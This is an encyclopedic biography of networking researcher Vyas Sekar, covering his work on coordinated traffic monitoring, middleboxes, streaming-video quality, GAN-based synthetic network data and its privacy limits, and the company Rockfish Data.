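# Vyas Sekar: networking and security researcher at Carnegie Mellon

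## Education and doctoral work on network monitoring, to 2010

Vyas Sekar is a computer scientist who studies the performance and security of computer networks. He is the Tan Family Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Carnegie Mellon University. According to his university profile, he also co-founded the synthetic-data company Rockfish Data and is Chief Scientist at Conviva, which analyses streaming video.

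Sekar earned a BTech in computer science and engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras in 2003, according to IIT Madras' alumni page *Prof. Vyas Sekar*. That year he won the President of India Gold Medal, which the institute gives to the graduating BTech student with the best academic record (IIT Madras, *Convocation 2019*, 2019).

Sekar completed a PhD in computer science at Carnegie Mellon in 2010. Michael Reiter and Hui Zhang co-chaired his thesis committee, which also included David Andersen and, from AT&T's research laboratory, Walter Willinger. The thesis is about how the operators of a large network can find out what is happening across all of it when they have to rely on hundreds of separate devices, each with little memory to spare.

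### Routers, flows and sampling

Data crosses a network in packets, small chunks that each carry a header with source and destination addresses. A router reads the header and passes the packet on towards its destination. Packets with the same addresses, ports (numbers that identify the program at each end) and protocol make up a flow, roughly one conversation between two machines. Network operators keep records of flows, which they first used for billing and capacity planning, and later also to spot attacks and work out afterwards where they began.

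A busy router lacks the fast memory to record every flow. The usual remedy was packet sampling, in which the router picks packets at random, typically between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, and builds its flow records from those. Sampling is good enough for measuring volume but poor for finding out who talked to whom, because small flows are less likely to be recorded. At a rate of one in a hundred, a flow of 1,000 packets will almost certainly show up, while a flow of a single packet has a 1% chance. Security analysts often care most about small flows, because a machine that probes its neighbours for weaknesses may send only a packet or two to each.

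Operators bought middleboxes for jobs that routers could not do. Carpenter and Brim (2002), in *Middleboxes*, define these as devices on the path between two machines that do anything beyond a router's normal work, and credit Lixia Zhang with coining the word. Firewalls, caches and intrusion detectors are all middleboxes. In the doctoral thesis *Effective Network Management via System-Wide Coordination and Optimization*, Sekar (2010) objects that each middlebox does one narrow job, so every new need requires another box, often a proprietary one whose workings the operator cannot inspect.

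### The argument of the thesis

Sekar argued that operators had goals for the whole network but could only configure one device at a time. Without coordination, devices duplicate work, and some locations become overloaded while others have spare capacity. He did not expect faster hardware to fix this, because traffic was growing about as fast as hardware was improving. He proposed managing the network as one system and treating monitoring, security and performance as problems of allocating scarce resources.

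Three principles follow from this. The first is to choose simple functions for the devices and decide systematically where each function should run. The second is to coordinate the devices with a lightweight mechanism so that they complement one another. The third is to use mathematical optimisation to decide how much work each device does, given its capacity and the operator's goals. Sekar applied these principles to traffic monitoring, redundancy elimination (not sending the same content over the network twice), and intrusion detection and prevention. He acknowledged that the components of the monitoring system had all appeared separately in earlier work, and said that its contribution was to combine them.

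### cSamp, step by step

The monitoring system CSAMP, short for coordinated sampling, came first. Sekar, Reiter and colleagues presented it at NSDI, a conference on networked systems, in San Francisco in April 2008.

cSamp samples flows instead of packets. When a packet arrives, the router feeds the header fields that define its flow into a hash function, a formula that turns them into a number between 0 and 1. The number looks random, but the same flow always gives the same number. The router holds a range, say 0 to 0.3, and records the flow only if the number falls inside it. All packets of a flow therefore meet the same fate, and a one-packet flow has the same 30% chance as an enormous one.

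The routers can then coordinate with almost no overhead. They all use the same hash function, and their ranges don't overlap on any given route. Only the router that holds 0.3 to 0.6 records a flow whose number is 0.45, so the routers never have to exchange information about what they have recorded.

That leaves the question of how long each range should be. It is not trivial, because a router in the middle of the network sits on many routes at once, and memory that it spends on one is gone for the others. A central computer works out the division as a linear program, a standard kind of problem in which one maximises a weighted sum within limits that are also weighted sums. A "route" here means all the traffic that enters the network at one particular router and leaves at another. The quantities are:

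- T_i, the number of flows on route i during a measurement interval, for instance five minutes;
- d_ij, the share of those flows that router j records;
- C_i, the coverage of route i, meaning the share of its flows that some router records;
- L_j, the capacity of router j, meaning the number of flows it can record and report in the interval.

The program maximises the total number of distinct flows on record,

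Σ_i (T_i × C_i),

under these constraints:

- Σ_i (d_ij × T_i) ≤ L_j for every router j, summing over the routes that pass through it, so that no router takes on more than it can hold;
- C_i = Σ_j d_ij for every route i, summing over the routers along it;
- d_ij ≥ 0, and θ ≤ C_i ≤ 1.

The equation for C_i holds only because the ranges are disjoint. If they overlapped, the sum would count some flows twice. The floor θ makes coverage fairer. Without it, a solution could maximise the total and still leave some routes with no recorded flows, because each recorded flow adds one to the total whichever route it is on. cSamp therefore first finds the highest minimum coverage that every route can have at the same time, then sets θ to that value and maximises the total. Finally, the central computer turns shares into ranges by moving along each route and giving each router the next slice of the line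 from 0 to 1.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 flows cross three routers in a row, and each router can record 300. If each router independently samples 30% of the flows, all three miss a given flow with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Their 900 slots then hold, on average, about 657 distinct flows and 243 duplicates. If the routers instead coordinate, taking the ranges 0 to 0.3, 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.6 to 0.9, the same slots hold 900 distinct flows. In the notation above, T is 1,000, each L_j is 300, each d_ij is 0.3 and C is 0.9.

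### How well it worked, and what it took for granted

Sekar and colleagues ran most of their tests in simulation, on maps of two academic networks and five commercial ones. They had no traffic data for the commercial networks, so they modelled the traffic from city populations. They reported that cSamp observes more than twice as many flows as uniform packet sampling, though the factor ranged from 1.8 to 3.3 across the comparisons. They let each site hold 400,000 flow records but gave packet sampling unlimited memory, which favoured it over cSamp.

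Much of that gain, though, comes from sampling flows rather than packets, which doesn't require coordination. A more informative comparison is with a hypothetical scheme in which each router samples flows independently and fills its memory. cSamp covered 14% to 32% more flows than that scheme, somewhat less than the 37% gain in the three-router illustration. Coordination helped more with the other goals. The independent scheme produced duplicates equal to up to 33% of the number of distinct flows, and its worst-covered routes had much lower coverage than cSamp's. In another test, the team added 1,000 single-packet flows to real traffic records to imitate the commands an attacker sends to hijacked machines. On average, cSamp caught 12 times as many of them as packet sampling did.

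The central computer needs T_i in advance but can only estimate it. If the estimates are off by at most a fraction ε, the system can scale every d_ij down by that fraction and stay within capacity. Sekar and colleagues prove that the minimum coverage is then at least (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) of the best possible, and the total at least the square of that. An error of 1% therefore lowers the minimum coverage by at most about 2% and the total by at most about 4%.

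Real traffic varies by more than 1%, so cSamp starts from the previous week's figures for the same hour and corrects them every five minutes. The correction deliberately errs high because a router that has run out of memory undercounts its traffic. The system lowers an estimate only when the routers monitoring that route had memory to spare. On two weeks of records from Internet2, an American academic network, coverage stayed close to what perfect knowledge of the traffic would have given, although the team assumed in this test that no routes changed.

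Central control also looked feasible. The computation took less than 11 seconds even for networks of more than 300 routers, and the team argued that operators already distributed configurations from a central point.

cSamp also assumes that each router knows which route a packet is on, but a router in the middle of the network usually cannot tell where a packet came in. The entry router therefore has to write a label into the packet's header, which means upgrading equipment and altering packets. Two years later, in *Coordinated Sampling sans Origin-Destination Identifiers*, Sekar, Gupta and colleagues (2010) conceded that because of these requirements cSamp "lacks a practical deployment path".

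Their replacement, cSamp-T, uses only information available locally at each router, namely which neighbour the packet came from and which one it goes to next. As a result, ranges on a route can overlap again, so coverage is no longer a simple sum. Finding the exact optimum becomes NP-hard, which makes it impractical for a sizable network. An approximate method still reached more than 85% of cSamp's total coverage. Guaranteeing a minimum for every route was harder. To raise that minimum to 80% of cSamp's level, an operator would have to add 20% more memory overall or upgrade about 6% of the entry routers to write labels.

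### Redundancy elimination and intrusion detection

Much network traffic repeats itself, as when many people fetch the same file. A device can replace a string of data it has sent before with a short pointer, and a device further on can restore the string from its own memory. An earlier proposal had routers compress and restore traffic on every link. Sekar describes an alternative, SmartRE, in which the entry router compresses the traffic once and routers further along the path share the work of restoring it. Compressing takes more work, at around ten memory lookups per packet against about three for restoring, so it makes sense to keep it away from the busy core. The routers on a path divide the stored packets among themselves by hash range, as in cSamp. In simulations, SmartRE saved four to five times as much traffic as the link-by-link method, and 80% to 90% of what devices with unlimited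 memory and speed could save.

A monitoring system may miss some flows, but an intrusion detector should examine everything, so Sekar reverses the optimisation for intrusion detection, making full coverage a constraint and minimising the load on the busiest machine. Some analyses must run at a particular router. Detecting that a computer is scanning others, for example, requires all the traffic that the computer starts, and only the router where it connects is sure to receive it all. Other analyses, such as matching packets against known malicious code, can run anywhere on the traffic's path.

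Sekar added coordination between sites to Bro, an existing intrusion detection program, and emulated a network of 11 sites. Compared with running a separate detector at the edge of each site, coordination cut the highest processing load by 50% and the highest memory load by 20%. The saving came largely from New York, the busiest site, because some of its work could move to quieter sites. Sekar measured only load, but he designed the system to detect exactly what a single detector would and checked by hand that the outputs matched.

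### The limitations Sekar lists

In the last chapter of his thesis, Sekar responds to objections to his approach. Several of the optimisation problems are NP-hard, which raises doubts about scale, but he says the shortcuts in the thesis can handle networks of hundreds of nodes. He argues that rough traffic figures are good enough as inputs because the largest streams of traffic are also the most stable. He is more concerned about errors in routing data. These slightly reduce coverage in cSamp, but they can produce wrong results in SmartRE and intrusion detection, because the router that holds the necessary data may no longer be on the packet's path. He also expects some operators to distrust an optimiser's settings when they make no intuitive sense. He replies that the proprietary boxes operators already buy are harder to understand, though he grants that better visual tools would help.

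The last objection is that an intruder might guess a fixed plan and steer traffic around it, whereas random sampling is hard to predict. Sekar suggests assigning the ranges at random and seeding the hash function with a secret key. For intrusion prevention, where devices block traffic as well as inspect it, he also tried a method that revises the plan as the mix of attacks changes. In a preliminary simulation, it came within 15% of the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. However, the attacks in that simulation varied at random, and he left attackers who adapt deliberately to future work.

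## After the doctorate: middleboxes, measurement and video delivery

### From Intel Labs to Carnegie Mellon

By 2011 Sekar was working at Intel Labs. He was still a research scientist there in May 2012, when Stony Brook University announced his appointment in *Five New Assistant Professors to Join the Department* (2012). He started at Stony Brook that autumn as a tenure-track assistant professor of computer science.

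At Stony Brook he kept working with Michael Reiter, who had co-chaired his thesis committee. The US Office of Naval Research gave Sekar $358,000 for a joint project on intrusion detection that could keep up with growing traffic. In *Stony Brook University Computer Science Department teams with University of North Carolina* (Cesaria, 2013), Sekar says that buying faster hardware is a poor solution because upgrades can take three to five years and "leave the network vulnerable in the interim". Later in 2013, he joined researchers from four other universities on a five-year cloud security project funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF).

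He had moved to Carnegie Mellon's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering by October 2015. He was still an assistant professor there after winning two awards in 2016, according to a biography from IIT Madras. He is now a full professor and holds the Tan Family chair. Carnegie Mellon also lists a courtesy appointment in computer science and an affiliation with CyLab, its security and privacy institute, where he co-directs an initiative on enterprise security.

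### Too many boxes

In his thesis, Sekar had complained that every new need in a network meant another middlebox. At Intel Labs, he and his co-authors counted 636 middleboxes in one large enterprise network, which had about 900 routers. These included 166 firewalls, 127 intrusion detectors, 110 media gateways and 67 load balancers, as well as proxies and devices for remote access.

Operators pay to run the middleboxes as well as to buy them. The boxes come from different vendors, each with its own management tools, so staff have to learn and configure them separately. The operator also has to buy each one with enough capacity for its own busiest hour, which leaves it partly idle for the rest of the day.

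Sekar, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2011) proposed building middleboxes as software that runs on general-purpose machines and that operators manage through open interfaces. Researchers had already applied these ideas to switches and routers, and the team argued that middleboxes deserved at least as much attention. In 2012 Sekar co-authored work on two systems that developed the idea, one keeping the machines inside a company's network and the other moving them outside it.

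### CoMb: several functions on one machine

In *Design and Implementation of a Consolidated Middlebox Architecture* (2012), Sekar, Egi and colleagues presented CoMb, which runs many middlebox functions on shared hardware under a single controller.

Sharing a machine saves capacity because functions are busy at different times. Suppose a firewall needs 80 units of processing power at midday and 30 at night, while a device that compresses overnight backups needs 30 at midday and 80 at night. Two separate boxes would need 160 units in total, while a shared machine would need 110.

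It also avoids repeated work. Many middleboxes begin by reassembling packets into a session and working out which protocol it uses. On a shared machine, one module can do this for all of them.

The harder problem is deciding which machine should do what. A session may have to pass through a firewall, then an intrusion detector, then a proxy, in that order. If each of these could run anywhere along the route, the controller would have to keep track of the order across machines. CoMb avoids this by running everything a session needs on one machine. The controller then only has to set, for each class of traffic, the share that each machine along the route will handle. It calculates these shares with a linear program close to the one for intrusion detection in the thesis.

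Sekar and colleagues built a prototype of CoMb in Click, a toolkit for assembling routers from software modules. They reported that CoMb cut the cost of equipping a network by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5, and the imbalance in load between machines by a factor of 2 to 25. The range for load imbalance is unsurprisingly wide, since a network whose load is already well spread has little to gain from spreading it further.

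Consolidation has drawbacks. A general-purpose processor does less work per second than a chip built for one job, a crash can take out several functions at once, and rival vendors would have to let their programs run side by side. The prototype partly addresses the first problem by showing that ordinary servers can run the design, but whether vendors would agree is a commercial question it can't answer.

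### APLOMB: middleboxes in the cloud

The other system, APLOMB, has a company rent middlebox processing from a cloud provider. Sherry, Hasan and colleagues described it in *Making Middleboxes Someone Else's Problem* (2012). They based the design on a survey of 57 enterprise networks, which ranged from under 1,000 machines to more than 100,000. They found that middleboxes were expensive and complex to manage and created new ways for a network to fail.

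With APLOMB, the company keeps a simple gateway at the edge of its network. The gateway sends traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the provider, whose software filters and inspects it before passing it on. Replies have to come back the same way, because a firewall usually needs to inspect both directions of a connection. The provider can add machines when traffic rises and switch to a spare when one fails, so the company no longer has to buy enough equipment for its busiest hour.

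The obvious drawback is delay. In the simplest design, every packet travels to the provider, back to the company and then out to the internet. APLOMB instead lets the provider forward packets directly to their destination, and it chooses a provider site that adds little delay. For incoming traffic, it changes the company's entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book, so that outsiders contact the provider first.

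In a case study of a real enterprise, Sherry and colleagues found an average added delay of 1.1 milliseconds, too short for users to notice, and a median increase in bandwidth use of 3.8%. They also estimated that a typical large enterprise could outsource more than 90% of its middlebox hardware. The delay depends heavily on how far a company is from its provider's nearest data centre.

Trust is a harder problem because an intrusion detector has to read traffic, so encrypting the tunnel hides the traffic from outsiders but not from the provider. Sherry and colleagues reply that other cloud services raise the same concern and companies have adopted them anyway. That is a fair prediction of what customers will accept, but the provider can still see their traffic. Sherry later worked on privacy and fault tolerance for middleboxes in the cloud.

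### UnivMon: one summary for many questions

Sekar also returned to measurement. cSamp had spread the recording of flows across routers, but an operator who wants only a few statistics needs much less than a full set of flow records. A sketch is a small table of counters that a router updates with every packet and that software can later use to estimate some property of the traffic. Most sketches serve one purpose, such as finding the largest flows, counting distinct flows, or measuring entropy, which is how evenly the traffic is spread. A router needs a separate sketch for each, and the operator has to choose the statistics in advance.

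Sekar co-authored *One Sketch to Rule Them All* (Liu, Manousis and colleagues, 2016), which presented UnivMon. Routers running UnivMon keep one general-purpose summary of their traffic, and the operator can decide afterwards which statistics to estimate from it.

The summary has several levels, each with its own sketch. The first sketch covers all flows and keeps a list of the largest, which are the ones it can estimate well. A hash function then picks about half of the flows, and the second sketch covers only those. The third covers about half of those, and so on. A flow too small to make the first list may be among the largest at a later level. Because the number of flows halves each time, a million flows need only about 20 levels.

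To answer a question, software outside the router applies a function g to the size of each flow and estimates the sum over all flows. If g is 1 for every flow that exists, the sum is the number of distinct flows. If g(x) is x log x, the sum gives the entropy after a simple adjustment. The software starts at the last level and works back to the first, using

Y_j = 2Y_(j+1) + Σ_i (1 − 2h_i) g(x_i).

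Here Y_j is the estimate for level j, and the sum is over the large flows listed at that level. The size of flow i is x_i, and h_i is 1 if the flow was also picked for the next level and 0 otherwise.

Doubling the next level's estimate makes up for the half of the flows that level leaves out. This works for small flows, which roughly average out, but not for large ones, so the second term corrects for each large flow individually. Suppose there are eight flows, one of 100 packets and seven of a single packet, and the operator wants the total, 107. If the next level contains the large flow and three small ones, its total is 103. Doubling gives 206, and subtracting the large flow once gives 106. If the next level contains four small flows instead, doubling gives 8, and adding the large flow gives 108.

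The method works only if g grows, roughly, no faster than the square of the flow's size. In tests on recorded traffic, Liu and colleagues found UnivMon about as accurate as sketches designed for a single task, and sometimes more accurate. They also applied the network-wide coordination from Sekar's thesis to sketches, dividing the work among switches so that an operator could query the whole network as if it were one device.

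### Video quality and viewing time

Hui Zhang, the other co-chair of Sekar's thesis committee, co-founded Conviva. While at Intel Labs, Sekar worked with Zhang and others at Conviva on a study of whether poor streaming quality makes people watch less. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Video Quality on User Engagement* (Dobrian, Awan and colleagues, 2011), used data from Conviva's software, which runs inside the video players on its customers' sites. The software can therefore record what viewers experience, including problems a server cannot detect, such as a frozen picture. The study covered more than two million views by over a million people in autumn 2010.

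The team looked at five measures of quality:

- join time, the wait before the video starts;
- buffering ratio, the share of the session that the viewer spends waiting for a stalled video;
- the rate of buffering events, which picks up frequent short stalls;
- average bitrate, the amount of data per second in the stream, which largely determines how sharp the picture is;
- rendering quality, the share of the video's frames that the player actually displays.

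Many viewers leave within seconds even when the quality is perfect, because the video does not interest them, and this obscures the effect of quality. The team therefore grouped sessions with similar quality, averaged the viewing time in each group and calculated Kendall's rank correlation between the quality measure and average viewing time. This correlation is −1 if average viewing time always falls as the measure rises and 1 if it always rises. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, so these figures are a poor guide to how well one could predict when a particular viewer will leave.

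Dobrian and colleagues report the following median correlations with viewing time, from two providers for each type of video:

| Type of video | Join time | Buffering ratio | Rendering quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, on demand (35–60 minutes) | −0.17, −0.23 | −0.61, −0.67 | 0.38, 0.41 |
| Live | −0.49, −0.36 | −0.81, −0.67 | −0.16, −0.09 |
| Short, on demand (2–5 minutes) | 0.06, 0.12 | −0.53, −0.38 | 0.34, 0.33 |

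Buffering had the strongest relationship with viewing time for every type of video. To estimate this effect, the team fitted straight lines to sessions with a buffering ratio of up to 10%, where the relationship looked linear. Each extra percentage point of buffering was associated with a median loss of about one minute of viewing for long videos, two for live video and almost none for short clips. For a match near the end of the 2010 football World Cup, the loss was 3.8 minutes. Live players can store only a few seconds of video without falling behind the event, so they have less protection when the connection slows.

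For live video, people whose players displayed fewer frames watched slightly longer, which looked wrong at first. The team suspected that many were listening to sports commentary with the player in a background window, and that the player was dropping frames to save processing power. When they tried this themselves, a hidden player displayed only about 20% of frames, which matched a peak in the viewing data.

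The other puzzle was that bitrate had almost no correlation with viewing time for long videos, yet knowing it helped considerably in predicting viewing time. Dobrian and colleagues measured this with information gain, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Correlation alone missed the relationship because viewing time peaked at 800 to 1,000 kilobits per second and dropped above that. Average bitrates in the higher range came mostly from players that had switched bitrate after running into buffering, so the drop was again largely due to buffering.

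Join time, the wait before a video starts, had little to do with how long people watched a single video, but over a week, viewers with longer waits watched less in total. Player designers therefore face a trade-off, because storing more video before starting prevents stalls but lengthens the wait.

The paper often describes these correlations as effects, but people with slow connections might watch less for other reasons. Krishnan and Sitaraman (2012), in *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior*, addressed this by comparing viewers who were matched on factors such as location, connection type and the video they watched, but received different quality. Viewers whose stalls added up to 1% of the video's length watched about 5% less of it than similar viewers with no stalls. Matching cannot rule out every hidden difference, but the result makes it much more likely that buffering itself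 causes people to watch less.

In August 2022, Conviva (2022) still described Sekar as an academic collaborator, and Zhang was its Chief Scientist. Sekar has since taken over that title, and an Apollo Telemedicine Networking Foundation biography, on a page dated 2024, lists him as Chief Scientist.

### Honours

The video study won a Test of Time Award in 2022 from SIGCOMM, the networking research group of the computing society ACM. The award goes to papers still useful 10 to 12 years after publication, and SIGCOMM credited this one with a lasting influence on how streaming services adapt to network conditions. Sekar had chaired the award committee in 2016.

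In 2016 he also received SIGCOMM's Rising Star Award, for researchers within ten years of their highest degree. ACM SIGCOMM's *SIGCOMM Rising Star Award Winners* cites his work on middleboxes, video quality as viewers experience it, and network security.

That October the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that a paper he had co-authored had won its annual competition for the best scientific cybersecurity paper. There were 54 nominations, according to the Science of Security Virtual Organization's *4th Annual Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winners*. The winning paper, Moon, Sekar and Reiter's *Nomad* (2015), addresses a risk of cloud computing. Customers' programs often share a physical machine, and a malicious customer can sometimes work out another's secrets from side channels, such as traces in the processor's shared memory. Engineers usually block these channels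 one at a time. With Nomad, the provider keeps moving customers between machines so that no two share one long enough for much to leak. This can also protect against side channels that nobody has discovered yet, as long as they leak slowly enough.

Sekar has also received an NSF CAREER award for early-career researchers, the Internet Research Task Force's Applied Networking Research award, and Intel's Outstanding Researcher Award. His other honours include the CSAW Applied Security Research Prize, a Young Alumni Achiever Award from IIT Madras, and best paper awards at the SIGCOMM, CoNEXT and ACM Multimedia conferences.

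## Synthetic data and the founding of Rockfish Data

Sekar could study video quality because Conviva gave him its viewing records, but researchers seldom have such access. He had no real traffic records for the commercial networks in his cSamp tests. Companies worry that sharing traffic data will expose their customers, or business secrets such as how much hardware they run, and some restrict sharing even between their own divisions. As a result, other researchers often cannot repeat a published experiment, and an equipment maker may never see the traffic its products have to handle.

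Sekar has said that every piece of data is "a toxic asset" as well as a useful one, because a company can face heavy costs if its records leak. Carnegie Mellon University lists the remark under a Wall Street Journal item, *Why AI Is Creating a Data Security Crisis*.

A company can mask addresses and other identifying fields before it shares records, but masking more fields makes the records less useful. An alternative is to share synthetic data, which are artificial records produced by a model trained on real ones and meant to keep their useful statistical patterns. Network researchers had long built such models by hand, but an expert had to decide which features mattered and start again for each new kind of data. By 2019 Sekar, his Carnegie Mellon colleague Giulia Fanti and others were testing whether a generative adversarial network (GAN) could learn the patterns without an expert choosing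 the features.

### How a GAN works

A GAN consists of two neural networks with opposing goals. The generator, G, turns a list of random numbers, z, into a fake record. The discriminator, D, takes a record and outputs a number between 0 (fake) and 1 (real). In the original design, training looks for

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where x is a real record and E is an average over many records. The discriminator pushes the total up by scoring real records near 1 and fakes near 0. The generator pushes it down by making fakes that score high. The two train in turns, and the discriminator's scores show which way to adjust the generator.

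GANs don't require anyone to specify which patterns matter, but they are prone to mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of record even though the real data are varied.

### DoppelGANger: records that unfold over time

Fanti and Sekar co-authored *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which introduced DoppelGANger. The team presented the work at the Internet Measurement Conference in 2020. DoppelGANger handles records that combine fixed attributes with a series of measurements. In one of the team's datasets, each record describes the traffic to a Wikipedia page. The attributes include the type of access, such as mobile or desktop, and the series is the number of views on each of 550 days.

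A basic GAN generates all of this at once, and the team found that the results were poor. DoppelGANger generates the attributes first, then feeds them to a separate network at every step of the series so that the measurements match them. The attributes still came out poorly for long series, apparently because a discriminator that evaluates hundreds of numbers together gives little useful feedback on a handful of them. The team added a second discriminator that evaluates only the attributes.

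The series comes from a recurrent neural network, which normally generates one step at a time and keeps an internal summary of the steps so far. Over more than a few hundred steps, such networks tend to lose information about the earlier ones, so DoppelGANger generates several steps in each pass. At ten days per pass, 550 days take 55 passes, close to the team's recommendation of about 50. Generating more steps per pass reduces the number of passes but makes each one harder.

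Large differences in scale between series also seemed to make mode collapse worse. Some Wikipedia pages, for example, always get more than 2,000 views a day and others always fewer than ten. DoppelGANger rescales each series separately to a common range and stores its original minimum and maximum as extra attributes. After rescaling, a series that moves between 99 and 101 has the same range as one that moves between −1 and 1. DoppelGANger also generates a minimum and maximum for each new series and uses them to restore a realistic scale.

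The team also used home broadband measurements from the US Federal Communications Commission and records of computing tasks on a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. On the Wikipedia data, they measured autocorrelation, which is how closely a page's views track its own views a given number of days earlier. Real views have a weekly and a yearly rhythm. Lin and colleagues report these errors, for which lower is better, and training times:

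| Method | Mean squared error in autocorrelation | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| DoppelGANger | 0.0009 | 17 |
| RCGAN (GAN for time series) | 0.0103 | 29 |
| Basic GAN | 0.0190 | 5 |
| Market Simulator (financial data) | 0.0324 | 6 |
| Recurrent network alone | 0.1222 | 22 |
| TimeGAN (GAN for time series) | 0.2384 | 258 |
| Autoregressive model | 0.2777 | 93 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.6030 | 8 |

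DoppelGANger still beat every other method when the team trained it on 500 pages and the others on 50,000. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to RCGAN, whose developers had tested it on series of at most 30 steps. The team used the published settings and acknowledged that other settings might have worked better.

They also tested whether synthetic records could replace real ones in training. They trained classifiers on synthetic versions of the Google data to predict how a task would end, then tested them on real records. One neural network was 43% more accurate when trained on DoppelGANger's records than on the next best method's, and 80% as accurate as when trained on real data. A company would probably not accept that loss in a working system, but a researcher who only wants to know which of two algorithms is better might. Five classifiers ranked in the same order on DoppelGANger's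 records as on the real data. They also ranked in that order on the autoregressive model's records, which the team considered poor, so the ranking test is weak evidence by itself.

### NetShare: packets and flows

Earlier GANs for packet data treated each packet as a separate row in a table. The ones Yin, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested never generated two packets of the same flow, which made their output useless for studying flow sizes. In *Practical GAN-based Synthetic IP Header Trace Generation using NetShare*, they treated each flow as a time series instead. Fanti and Sekar were again co-authors.

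NetShare merges the records from all measurement periods and groups them by flow. It then trains a version of DoppelGANger on the flows, with the addresses, ports and protocol as fixed attributes and the packets as the series. It takes logarithms of quantities with very large ranges, such as the number of bytes in a flow. To save computing time, NetShare cuts the data into ten slices, trains a model on the first, and uses that model as the starting point for models of the other nine, which can be trained in parallel. A tag on each flow records which slices it appears in, so the models can still learn about flows that cross a boundary.

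On six public datasets, NetShare's distributions of packet sizes, ports and other fields were on average 46% closer to the real ones than those of competing generators. The team also ran four sketches, including UnivMon, on real and synthetic packets to estimate the largest traffic counts. The sketches had the same accuracy ranking on both, so an engineer could have chosen the most accurate one without the real traffic.

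NetShare generates only packet headers, not their contents, and it does not reproduce the back-and-forth of a connection. GANs also have newer competitors, such as NetDiffusion, which uses the diffusion technique found in image generators. Its developers reported closer matches to real traffic than GANs achieve, according to MINT's *NetDiffusion will appear at ACM Sigmetrics 2024*.

### What synthetic records can reveal

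A generator can memorise parts of its training data and reproduce them. Researchers can test for this with a membership inference attack, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Lin and colleagues found that an attack on DoppelGANger trained on the Wikipedia data was right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but 99.5% of the time when the model was trained on only 200 records. They recommended training on more data, which runs against the common practice of releasing a small subset to protect privacy.

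Even if one attack fails, a better one might succeed. Differential privacy instead guarantees mathematically that adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and about 1 is a typical target. Developers usually limit each record's influence on each training step and add random noise. When Lin and colleagues did this with DoppelGANger, the synthetic series lost their realistic patterns over time as ε fell. They concluded that existing methods were "not a viable solution".

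For NetShare, Yin and colleagues proposed training the model on public traffic first and adding noise only while adapting it to private records. On traffic from an internet backbone, with ε at about 24, the average error for numerical fields was 2.3 times as high as with no privacy protection, compared with 3.5 times as high without the public training. The benefit was smaller when the public traffic came from a different kind of network.

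Yin and colleagues call this a moderate guarantee, but at their exact ε of 24.24, e^ε is more than 30 billion, so the formula by itself rules out very little. The results were also erratic. With public training, the error was 0.12 at an ε of about 27 but 0.38 at about 36, although a higher ε means weaker privacy and should normally allow better data. The team acknowledged that the loss of accuracy might still be too great for practical use. *NetDPSyn* (2024) describes a differentially private method that treats traffic as a table and builds synthetic records from statistics about its columns instead of using a GAN.

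Outside researchers later tested NetShare with no added noise. In *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) found that NetShare leaked some real IP addresses, though less severely than two newer generators, and revealed little about which machines communicated with each other. In general, the addresses that appeared most often in the training data were the most likely to leak, and these often belong to important servers.

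Tran and colleagues also compared the distributions of sensitive fields, such as packet size, and found that NetShare's were the furthest from the real ones overall. They count this as better privacy. Yin and colleagues would count it as a failure because they use the same kind of distance to measure accuracy, so by these measures a data owner cannot have both privacy and accuracy for these fields.

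### Rockfish Data

Sekar, Fanti, Muckai Girish and Nathan Haugo founded Rockfish Data in 2022 to sell synthetic data to companies and public agencies. Girish, who had worked at AT&T and Juniper Networks, is chief executive. The engineering team started work in early 2023, according to *Overcoming Data Bottlenecks and Scarcity* (2025), a case study by the mobile operators' trade association, GSMA. In January 2025 Rockfish Data announced a $4 million seed round led by Emergent Ventures, which brought its total funding to nearly $6 million. Axios' *This is AI's brain on AI* (2024) described Sekar as co-founder and chief technology officer, while his current university profile lists him only as a co-founder.

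The company's product uses GANs and other AI tools, and Rockfish says customers' real records stay on their own systems. Rockfish names the US Army and the Department of Homeland Security as users, and GSMA also lists Ford, Deutsche Telekom and Conviva. Sekar is Conviva's Chief Scientist, so Conviva is not an independent reference.

Girish told GSMA that Rockfish's data had raised the accuracy of some AI models by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the case study does not identify the models. GSMA also writes that no one could infer anything from the synthetic records about the real transactions or the people who made them. Sekar's published research does not support such a strong claim for GANs. Rockfish gives customers privacy scores based on measures such as how often rows repeat, which can reveal some problems but cannot rule out others.

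Customers can also change the data deliberately. Girish gives the example of requesting a million data points from a radio network with ten times the usual outages. This is useful because rare faults leave few real records, but Lin and colleagues had warned about such large changes. If someone asks DoppelGANger for a cluster with many more large jobs, it will generate them with the same memory use as before. A real cluster might run out of memory, which the model cannot predict if it never happened in the training data.

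In July 2024, Sekar told Axios that AI-generated data was "an amazingly useful technology" but warned that using it indiscriminately would cause problems. He saw value in both real and generated data for any application. The article discussed an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a language model on its own output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced text about jackrabbits. Performance did not suffer when the researchers kept 10% of the original human-written data.

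### AgentFuel and AHA

Rockfish has also used synthetic data to test LLM agents. An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses actions, has software carry them out, and uses the results to choose the next ones. Several companies sell agents that answer plain-language questions about business data. *Generating Expressive and Customizable Evals for Timeseries Data Analysis Agents with AgentFuel* (Maddi, Naval and colleagues, 2026), which Sekar and Girish co-authored, presents a tool for testing these agents.

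The team classified 92% to 96% of the questions in three widely used benchmarks as needing only a simple lookup or total. Companies often ask questions that depend on the order and timing of events, such as whether a shopper abandoned a cart within ten minutes of adding three items.

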